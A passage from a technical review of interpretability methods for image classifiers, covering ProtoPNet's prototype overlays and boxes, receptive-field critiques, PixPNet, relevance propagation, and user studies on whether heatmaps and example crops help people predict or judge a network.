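The last column applies the same idea to sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, Ro and colleagues took the five images that activated it most and measured how far its activation map moved between the two crops, as a share of the grid's diagonal. They call a feature global if its map moved more than a threshold, which they set for each model from the distribution of the scores. The thresholds correspond to roughly 2.6 to 4.2 patches, and because they differ between models, the three percentages are not strictly comparable. In CLIP-L/14, the global features were about 64 times as active in outlier tokens as in ordinary ones, while the local features were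 half as active.

Ro and colleagues tested a simple classifier that labels every part of a scene using features from CLIP-B/16. Removing the local features cut its average overlap with the correct regions from 25.9% to 11.7%, while removing the global features left it almost unchanged at 26.0%. This supports the view that local features hold most of the information about what is where, and that their positions on an image are meaningful. A crop around a global feature's most active token, however, could show a different patch after a shift of 14 or 16 pixels.

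A feature's highest activation can stay at the same position without proving that the evidence lies there. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" feature that requires eyes, a nose and an open mouth. If such a feature always has its highest activation at the mouth, it will count as local under the shift test, and a crop of the mouth will leave out part of what activates it.

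## What goes wrong when one kind of picture is read as another?

ProtoPNet, the classifier that compares parts of an image with stored training patches, explains its decisions with a figure that is easy to misread in two ways. The colour overlay looks like an attribution map but shows similarity to a stored patch, and the box looks like the area the network compared but comes from enlarging a coarse grid. Several groups have measured how far the overlay and the box are from the pixels that determine the result.

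### From a 7 × 7 grid to a box

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet to justify its decisions by example. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the figure shows a box around the bird's head beside a woodpecker's head from the training set, and does the same for the wing. The network itself compares lists of numbers, not image patches:

1. The convolutional layers of an existing type of classifier, called the backbone, turn a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
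2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The bird classifier has ten prototypes for each of 200 species.
3. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to every cell's list and converts it into a similarity, s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). This gives a similarity map of 49 values.
4. The network keeps the highest of the 49 values and drops the others.
5. It multiplies the highest values of all the prototypes by learned weights and adds them up to get the class scores.

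The small constant ε prevents division by zero. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) uses ε = 0.0001, so an exact match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The woodpecker's head scored 6.499 and its wing 4.392, which correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012.

Each prototype is a list of numbers with no appearance of its own, so training includes a step that replaces it with the nearest list from any training image of the same class. Afterwards, every prototype is identical to the list for one cell of one training image.

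To draw the picture, Chen and colleagues enlarge the similarity map to image size by bicubic interpolation. They keep the 5% of pixels with the highest values and draw the smallest rectangle around them. In a 224 × 224 image, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, or two and a half cells of the original map. The percentage is fixed, so even a prototype that resembles nothing in the image gets a box.

Chen and colleagues stress that ProtoPNet uses its explanations to classify images, unlike methods that explain a finished network. This is true of the similarity scores and their weights, but the enlargement and the box come afterwards and don't affect the class scores.

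### Two misreadings

The overlay shows how similar each cell is to the prototype, not how much it contributed to the decision. Only the cell with the highest similarity affects the class score, so the other 48 cells contribute nothing through that prototype, however bright they look. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) says that any smooth shading a viewer sees in the overlay most likely comes from the enlargement rather than the network.

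In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection to the box, which is that it is not the area from which the network computed the similarity. For most backbones in earlier work on ProtoPNet and its successors, the mean receptive field at this layer is 100% of the image, and the lowest mean is about 70%, for VGG19. The list in the winning cell can therefore depend on every pixel in the photograph, while the figure shows a small box as the part that matched. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) found that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

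Carmichael and colleagues also question the position of the box, which relies on the assumption that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. They point out that swapping the grid's rows and columns would break this correspondence. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity, wherever it occurs, so the class scores would stay exactly the same while the boxes moved to other parts of the image. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the boxes are in the right place.

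The seven-pixel classifier shows both problems. For input A, its three second-layer units, centred on pixels 3, 4 and 5, have the values 23, 17 and 20. Suppose a prototype has the value 23. The unit at pixel 3 matches it exactly, with a similarity of 9.2, so the box goes on pixel 3, which is black and contributed nothing to the 23. If we set pixel 2 to zero, the value of the unit at pixel 3 falls to 11. The best match is then the unit at pixel 5, with a similarity of only 0.1, and the box moves there even though nothing inside the original box has changed.

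### PixPNet: limiting the field and marking all of it

Carmichael and colleagues propose a modified network, PixPNet, with two main remedies. It takes features from an earlier layer of the backbone, where the receptive fields are smaller. It also calculates the exact receptive field of every cell and draws that instead of an enlarged map.

Their heatmap starts at zero everywhere. The method then raises each pixel to the highest similarity among the cells whose receptive fields contain it. For input A and the prototype 23, pixels 1 to 5 get 9.2 and pixels 6 and 7 get 0.1. The map correctly includes every pixel that could have affected the match but, like a crop, it treats black pixel 3 the same as pixel 2.

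PixPNet also drops the learned weights of the last layer and computes each class score as the sum of ten similarities. In the original design, fully explaining one class score takes 4,000 numbers, because each of the 2,000 prototypes has a similarity and a weight.

The researchers compared the new map with the enlarged one by starting from an image of random pixels and restoring the original pixels in each map's order. The sooner the similarity returned to its original value, the better the map had ranked the pixels. They also measured consistency, the share of prototypes whose marked region contains the same body part in at least 80% of the images where that part is visible. The table shows results on uncropped bird photographs.

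| Backbone | Mean receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PixPNet map | Pixels needed, enlarged map | Consistency, PixPNet map | Consistency, enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% | 66.9% | 48.1% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% | 69.5% | 44.1% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
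| ResNet50, third block | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 97.8% | 47.9% | 53.5% |

The PixPNet map needed fewer pixels with every backbone, but its consistency was lower with ResNet50. The consistency scores are a weak test of the exact receptive fields, because the measure uses a fixed region of 72 × 72 pixels and the researchers resized their regions to match.

The accuracy of the narrowest PixPNet in the table is within ProtoPNet's range on uncropped photographs, which Chen and colleagues report as 72.7% to 75.7% for three single networks. The comparison may favour ProtoPNet, because Carmichael and colleagues found that its code lets accuracy on the test images influence training. They used separate validation images instead.

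Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts. This is plausible for the VGG13 version, whose mean field has the area of a square about 70 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, but hard to accept for versions whose field covers half the image or more. Their most accurate PixPNet, at 81.8%, has a mean field of 100%, so its exact map can't be used to rule out any part of the photograph. The VGG13 version is 6.4 percentage points less accurate. Its stability, the share of cases in which a prototype marks the same parts after random noise is added to the image, is also lower, at 45.0% compared with 64.7%.

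### Changing the image outside the box

A small box may still be a fair summary, because the effective field can be much smaller than the theoretical one. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this directly by changing only the pixels outside the box:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity in a test image.
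2. Draw its box. They used the top 10% of values instead of the top 5%, which tends to make the box larger.
3. Calculate how each pixel outside the box should change to lower that similarity, and change it by a small amount.
4. Repeat this 40 times, then compare the similarity and the box with the originals.

If the box contained everything that mattered, the similarity would stay the same when the image outside the box changed. In ProtoPNet with a ResNet34 backbone, it fell by 23.7% on average for photographs of birds and by 28.4% for photographs of cars. For the birds, the overlap between the old and new boxes was 76% of the area they covered together, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. With a VGG16 backbone, which has a narrower receptive field, the similarity for the birds fell by only 7.0%.

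These results confirm that pixels outside the box can influence the match, and the VGG16 result fits the idea that field size explains this. But the test looks for the most damaging changes, so it doesn't show how much the background normally matters. Even with these changes, ProtoPNet kept about three quarters of its similarity on average. Carmichael and colleagues are therefore right that the box can't guarantee that only the pixels inside it matter, but influence is spread much less evenly than a field of 100% suggests.

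Sacha and colleagues also tried to make the boxes more reliable by changing the training in two ways. The first, masking augmentation, alters half of the training images by covering one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, or by adding noise to them. The second is an alignment penalty, which grows with the difference between two similarity maps for each training image, one computed from the full image and the other with everything outside a prototype's most active region hidden. This trains the network to produce a similar map from the marked region alone.

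The table gives results for the version of each model that the researchers considered best. The other three models are successors of ProtoPNet. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, and TesNet measures similarity by projection instead of distance. Accuracy was measured on unaltered images.

| Model | Fall in similarity, ordinary training | Fall in similarity, new training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new training |
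|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

The new training doesn't seem to reduce accuracy if the settings are chosen well. With the strongest alignment penalty, ProtoTree's accuracy fell to 72.4%. For ProtoPNet, masking augmentation alone raised accuracy to 78.6% and reduced the fall in similarity to 5.0%. Adding the strongest penalty reduced the fall further, to 1.7%, but eliminated the gain in accuracy. The penalty also makes training take about 40% longer.

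This training leaves the theoretical receptive field unchanged. The low figures therefore show only that one type of attack outside the box no longer changes the score much, and pixels there may still influence it. The percentages also depend on each model's similarity formula. ProtoPNet's formula is so steep near an exact match that increasing the squared distance from 0 to 0.001 lowers the score by 26%. Sacha and colleagues attribute TesNet's robustness mainly to its different similarity function, so part of the gap between the two models may be a difference of scale.

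### Tracing the similarity back to the pixels

Instead of changing the network, one can keep ProtoPNet as it is and replace the enlarged map with an attribution map for the winning cell. Gautam and colleagues do this with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation:

1. Treat the prototype's similarity score as relevance and assign all of it to the winning cell.
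2. Divide it among the numbers in that cell's list, giving more to those that are closer to the prototype's.
3. Pass the relevance down through the backbone to the pixels by existing propagation rules.

In step 2, each number's share of the relevance is proportional to 1/(its squared difference + ε). If a list had only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, they would get about 80% and 20%.

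A PRP map can separate things that share a cell. In a well-known photo collection, 15% to 20% of the horse pictures contain a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's overlay highlighted the lower left corner, which contained both grass and the watermark. The PRP map assigned high relevance to parts of the watermark's text.

Gautam and colleagues then tested whether a user could remove such a shortcut using the overlays. They added a yellow square to every stop sign in the training images and trained a ProtoPNet. It recognised all the stop signs with the square, but only about 6% of those without it. None of the ten overlays for the stop-sign prototypes clearly marked the square, though prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to touch it. Removing both prototypes cut the accuracy on signs with the square from 100% to 21.6%, which suggested that these two were the cause. But after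 the team retrained only the last layer's weights, accuracy on those signs rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%.

The other eight prototypes therefore also carried information about the square, although their overlays pointed elsewhere. A simple explanation is that receptive fields are wide, so a cell far from the square can still respond to it. This experiment is stronger evidence against the overlays than a visual comparison, because it doesn't assume that PRP is correct. In a second network, trained with the square on only half of the stop signs, removing the two suspected prototypes left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. In the PRP maps for a test image, all ten prototypes assigned some relevance to the square, which may explain this result.

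### Do better maps find better patches?

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared enlarged maps with PRP and with SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. They blackened up to 2% of an image's pixels, starting with those each method ranked highest, and averaged the share of the similarity that remained at the winning cell. A low value means the method found pixels that matter. The table shows the results for bird photographs and a ResNet50 backbone, with a random ranking for comparison.

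| Method | ProtoPNet, prototypes | ProtoPNet, test images | ProtoTree, prototypes | ProtoTree, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged map | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad × input | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| PRP | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The enlarged map is hardly better than a random ranking for ProtoTree, but for ProtoPNet it is much better than random and only moderately worse than PRP. One reason for the difference is that ProtoPNet used photographs cropped to the bird, so a misplaced patch was still likely to fall on something relevant.

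The same experiment is relevant to the objection about wide fields. When the researchers deleted pixels in the order given by PRP, ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet50 lost over 80% of their similarity before 2% of the image was gone. ProtoTree's prototypes, and ProtoPNet's with VGG19, lost that much after about 7% was deleted. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the effective receptive field is probably close to these sizes. This supports the idea that a small patch can hold most of the evidence, but caution is again needed because the similarity formula is steep. A prototype matches its own training image exactly, so even a slight disturbance lowers its score sharply. Deleting random pixels also reduced the average similarity to 0.77, which suggests that the influence isn't confined to one small spot.

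Misplaced patches can make a network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its test patches counted as irrelevant. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. In a longer version of the study, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), they explain that a test patch on the background casts doubt on one decision, while a prototype on the background suggests a fault in the whole model. Most of these apparent faults came from the display, whereas in the stop-sign experiment the display hid a real fault.

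PRP also did better in the deletion test. Overlap with the bird alone wouldn't prove that PRP is right, since networks can use backgrounds. But PRP's advantage doesn't hold in every comparison. In the test by Carmichael and colleagues, which restores pixels to a random image, PRP needed 25.4% of the pixels with a ResNet18 backbone, compared with 96.8% for the enlarged map. With ResNet50, PRP needed all of them and the enlarged map needed 97.8%. The two studies used different networks and tests, so they don't settle which map is more faithful in general.

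Even a correctly placed patch doesn't prove the similarity claimed in "this looks like that". Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that two patches can have similar lists of numbers without looking alike to a person. They therefore argue that prototype networks with convolutional backbones are not yet explanations in themselves.

### Prototype models since 2025

Some recent work changes the display but not the networks. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that ProtoPool and the later PIPNet also used enlarged maps, but it uses PRP instead because enlargement assumes that the backbone preserves positions. PRP gives a more detailed picture of each match, subject to the reservations above, but does not change the influence of distant pixels.

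In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to change where in an image a network gets its evidence. Their network predicts concepts that a person can name, such as "black beak", and then predicts the class from them. Each concept has one prototype. During training, CLIP compares small crops of the image with the concept names, and these comparisons guide which prototypes belong to which cells. A penalty pushes each concept's score to depend most on the cells that resemble its prototype.

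Jeon and colleagues report better localisation than earlier models of this kind, with comparable accuracy. Three of their four localisation measures compare thresholded Grad-CAM maps with points or boxes that people used to mark the parts. These measures are partly circular because training directly shapes the maps they use. The penalty used in training calculates a cell's influence by multiplying its activations by their average gradients, as Grad-CAM does before it removes negative values.

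The fourth measure is more independent. It blackens the box around the relevant part and records how far the concept's score falls. A large fall shows that the score depended on something in the box, but not that the rest of the image had no effect. Testing that would require changing the pixels outside the box, as Sacha and colleagues did. The method also builds the assumption behind ProtoPNet's boxes into the training by pairing each cell with the crop at the same position. This may make the assumption more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee it the way a limited receptive field does.

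## Which kind of picture helps people understand a network?

Researchers test whether an explanation helps people by giving them a task with a known answer and comparing their scores with the score expected from guessing. The main tasks are predicting what a network will output, telling its right decisions from its wrong ones, spotting a false cue, and predicting what activates a unit. An explanation that helps with one task won't necessarily help with the others. For example, a heatmap may show which class a network prefers but not whether that class is correct.

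### Predicting the network's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people could learn to predict a classifier from its heatmaps. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After screening, about 240 remained in each of three scenarios, or roughly 30 in each of eight groups. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different method. A seventh saw no explanation, and the eighth saw a control heatmap that marks eye-catching parts of the image and has no connection to the classifier. The procedure had three steps:

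1. Study five images with the classifier's predictions and, in all groups but one, a heatmap for each.
2. Predict the classifier's output for seven new images, without heatmaps.
3. Repeat both steps twice.

Hiding the heatmaps in step 2 matters because a heatmap can reveal the label. If a method coloured the whole picture red for one class and blue for the other, people could predict every output without learning anything about the network.

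Each scenario had two classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The first used huskies and wolves, and a classifier that relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that are hard to separate by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The table shows the average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
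|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control heatmap | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for the huskies and wolves, as were the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The order of the methods probably changed between the first two scenarios because a coarse map is enough to separate an animal from the snow behind it but not to pick out the veins of a leaf.

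Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed with the foxes because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network used but not what it detected there. To check, they measured how similar the highlighted regions look between the two classes in each pair. The more similar the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped. However, this correlation is based on only three pairs of classes, and the clear failures all come from one pair.

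Example crops can show what a network responds to, which heatmaps leave out. Fel and colleagues ran the same experiment with CRAFT, their method for finding concepts in crops from many images, and with the older ACE. One group saw CRAFT's crops along with heatmaps that located each concept. Another saw only the crops, a condition that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes as global concepts without concept attribution maps. In the husky-and-wolf and leaf scenarios, CRAFT's crops and heatmaps together led to higher scores than ACE or any of the six heatmap methods. The crops alone also beat ACE and were among the best conditions in both scenarios. In the fox scenario, no group scored higher than the one that saw no explanations.

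This experiment comes closest to a direct comparison of heatmaps and crops, and it favours showing both. But CRAFT's crops summarise a whole class, so the experiment doesn't compare a heatmap with a crop of the same photograph. Fel was also a lead author of both the benchmark and CRAFT. The result for the foxes weakens the "where, not what" account, because here participants saw examples of what the network had picked up, and these didn't help them either.

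### Predicting the effect of hidden patches

Shitole and colleagues asked 60 engineering students to compare two partly covered versions of a photograph and choose the one that a classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. They divided the students into three groups. One group used structured attention graphs, which show several sufficient regions and the classifier's remaining confidence as patches are removed. Another used heatmaps from Grad-CAM, and the third used heatmaps from I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask using integrated gradients. Each student answered ten questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Guessing would give five correct answers on average.

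Students who saw the graph got 8.6 answers right on average. Those who saw heatmaps got 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, hardly better than guessing. One reason may be that heatmaps don't show how patches combine, which matters when some patches are hidden.

The task suits the graph particularly well because the graph consists of partly covered images with the classifier's confidence for each. The partly covered images in the questions were new, but students could click on an answer to highlight the entries in the graph that shared patches with it. The result is good evidence that people can use a record of such trials to predict the results of similar ones, but weaker evidence that they understand the network more broadly.

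A follow-up with 40 more students tested two reduced versions of the graph. Without the click feature, scores fell but were still significantly higher than with either kind of heatmap. The second version kept the clicks but showed only the sufficient regions, without the branches below them, much like a small set of crops. It also scored significantly lower than the full graph, and Shitole and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over heatmaps for it. The evidence for this task therefore supports sets of regions with their confidence values, but does not establish how well crops would work by themselves.

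### Telling right decisions from wrong ones

A user deciding whether to accept a prediction needs to know when the network is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four methods on this task in 19 studies, each with 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to training patches. The main comparison used photographs of birds without the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

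In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the heatmap methods, they also chose the class they thought the network had predicted.

| Result for bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
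|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Found the correct class, network right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Found the correct class, network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | no result | no result |
| Found the network's choice, network right | 69.2% | 50.4% | no result | no result |
| Found the network's choice, network wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | no result | no result |

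With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. A useful explanation would produce a large gap between the first two rows. The gap was 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet and 18 for BagNet, but 5 for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. This order may not be stable. On ImageNet photographs, where Kim and colleagues tested only the heatmap methods, the gap was 16 points for Grad-CAM and 2 for BagNet.

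In the second task, Grad-CAM did best when the network was right. When the network was wrong, participants found the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing, but more than half of them identified the class the network had chosen. Participants could apparently tell from the heatmaps which class the network favoured, which led them to the correct answer only when the network was right. Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations of correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing. The figures also fit a simpler account, in which people choose the class with the most convincing heatmap whether or not the network is right.

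BagNet is designed to predict the class with the most evidence in its heatmap, so participants could find its choice by picking the reddest of four heatmaps. Surprisingly, they succeeded only half the time when the network was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, probably because the heatmaps for the leading classes look nearly the same.

The differences between the columns don't show the effect of the kind of picture alone, because each of the four methods explains a different network. The researchers also simplified the more complex explanations. ProtoPNet's users saw the matched patches without most of the numbers, and ProtoTree's users made only the last two decisions in a tree with up to ten steps. Colin and colleagues argue that this kind of simplification makes the comparison unfair, because complexity is an important property of an explanation.

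However, simplification didn't make the matched patches convincing. Participants' ratings of how similar the patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with decision trees doesn't explain the poor results.

A newer study of heatmaps alone found even less benefit. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk 16 images each, with heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or LIME, and asked them to judge whether the classifier's prediction was correct. Their accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, although more than half described their experience with explanation methods as intermediate or advanced. If the reported rates treat a correct prediction as the positive case, participants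 accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, which is nearly the same pattern as for Grad-CAM on birds.

The study mainly aimed to compare three colour scales: blue-white-red, the similar but softer Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency. The choice of scale had no significant effect on accuracy. Colour may still matter for understanding, because people could hardly do the task with any of the scales, which left little room for a difference.

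The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, were as accurate as the others, but they were less confident and found that the task took more effort. This gap was wider with Cividis than with blue-white-red, and widest with Coolwarm. Labarta and colleagues take the results as support for CUE, their model of how people understand explanations, in which difficulty seeing a picture makes it harder to process. The confidence and effort ratings fit this model, but they show a difference in experience rather than in understanding.

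No convincing evidence supports any of the tested forms for this task. Heatmaps can help people find which of several classes a network prefers, but people can't reliably use them to tell when that class is wrong.

### Spotting a false cue

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* tests whether explanations expose a cue that a network shouldn't use. The researchers trained two VGG-16 classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and decided whether it had influenced the prediction, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The participants were five groups of 25 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and each group used a different explanation method.

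| Method | Noticed an influence when there was one | Reported none when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP, the other two methods, ranked between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. With all five methods, participants were better at noticing the influence than at ruling it out. Grad-CAM users raised a false alarm almost half the time, so their reports that the border mattered would have been weak evidence against the network.

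Users of Concept Relevance Propagation saw both concept heatmaps and example patches, so the result supports the combination but can't show which of the two helped. Achtibat and colleagues also point out that participants knew in advance which cue to look for. People inspecting a new network seldom know this.

In a second test of this kind, using the huskies and wolves, participants had no such warning, and Grad-CAM raised their accuracy in predicting the classifier's answers from 62% to 82%. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had used the same problem in an older experiment, but they asked people whether they trusted the classifier. Colin and colleagues measured whether people could apply what they had noticed to new images.

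There is therefore some evidence that heatmaps help with this task, and more evidence that heatmaps with example patches do. In both experiments, however, the false cue lay outside the object, where a coloured area is easy to interpret. A false cue within the object, such as the colour of an animal's fur, would be harder to spot.

### Predicting what activates a unit

The tasks so far concern a network's decisions. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) instead measures how well people predict a feature map's activation after seeing images that activate it strongly. It compares photographs with synthetic images, which a program creates by adjusting pixels until the activation is high.

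Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs they were more accurate, faster and more confident. Photographs were better in most layers, for experts and lay people, and for both hand-picked and randomly chosen feature maps. They were also better when participants had only one image to learn from. Accuracy with a single synthetic image was 65%.

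These results support the common practice of showing the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, but they don't test whether outlining the receptive field makes the photographs more useful. Some marking may help. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that when a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, a viewer can't tell whether it responds to the bird or the branch. Outlining a small receptive field could show which, but a large one would contain both.

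Researchers commonly show the nine images that activate a unit most strongly, but Nguyen and colleagues add that these may represent only one of several things the unit responds to. One unit in a version of AlexNet responded to the faces of both people and lions. If its top nine images all showed people, outlining or cropping them would not reveal that the unit also responded to lions.

Researchers have also tested crops without asking people to predict anything. Fel and colleagues showed machine learning experts and non-experts five crops from one class, four of which belonged to the same CRAFT concept, and asked them to find the odd one out. Participants found the concepts and their finer subdivisions coherent. Subdividing the concepts improved the results slightly, but the improvement was statistically significant only for non-experts. People can pass this test by noticing that four crops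 are green, whether or not the network uses the colour. The naming task that Zhou and colleagues gave to crowd workers has the same limit, since it measures how well a name fits a set of cut-outs, not whether the name predicts the unit's response to other images.

Photographs that strongly activate a unit therefore have the best evidence for helping people predict what activates it. None of these studies shows how much a receptive-field outline, a crop or a heatmap adds to the photographs.

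### Confidence, preference and faithfulness

Ranking the explanations by how clear people found them gives a different order from ranking them by correct answers. In the study with the black border, users of integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although their answers were hardly better than guessing. They and the users of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the highest ratings for clarity. Concept Relevance Propagation led to the most correct answers but received the lowest rating for clarity, perhaps because it presents more information. In the study by Labarta and colleagues, average confidence was 73%, while accuracy was 51.4%.

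With a suitable explanation, people's confidence can indicate whether their answers are correct. Students who used structured attention graphs were more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, while students who used heatmaps were about equally confident in both. The graphs took longer to read, so heatmaps would have scored better on a test of speed or ease of use.

People also like having explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. These answers measure how much people value explanations, which may differ from how much they learn from them. The same participants rated their own understanding lower after seeing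 their results on the task, and several said they had expected to do better.

Colin and colleagues also compared how useful each method was with its score on a deletion test, which measures faithfulness by removing pixels in order of relevance. Methods that scored well did not help people more, and there were signs of a weak negative relationship. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

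One possible explanation is that a faithful map can be too complicated to learn from. In the husky and wolf scenario, simpler heatmaps, measured by how well they compress as image files, were more useful, but the other scenarios did not confirm this. The deletion test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because it favours methods that replace missing pixels in the same way as the test does. The result is therefore a reason to measure both properties, not to prefer unfaithful heatmaps, since a simple picture of a wrong reason can be easy to remember and still lead to wrong predictions. Automatic measures of whether a heatmap covers the object cannot replace user studies, because Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between these measures and participants' confidence in Grad-CAM's predictions.

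### Comparing all three on one network

None of the studies cited here compares heatmaps, crops and receptive-field markings on the same model. Receptive-field markings are the least tested, since none of the studies has a group that sees only the outline of a receptive field. Concept Relevance Propagation uses receptive fields to crop its examples, but its users also saw heatmaps, and no group saw the explanation with one part removed.

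The gap exists partly because most of the tasks concern the class score, whose receptive field is normally the whole image. A fair comparison would have to use an internal unit with a fairly small receptive field. Groups of people could study the same photographs that strongly activate the unit, with a different marking for each group and no marking for a control group. All the groups could then predict the unit's response to new images.
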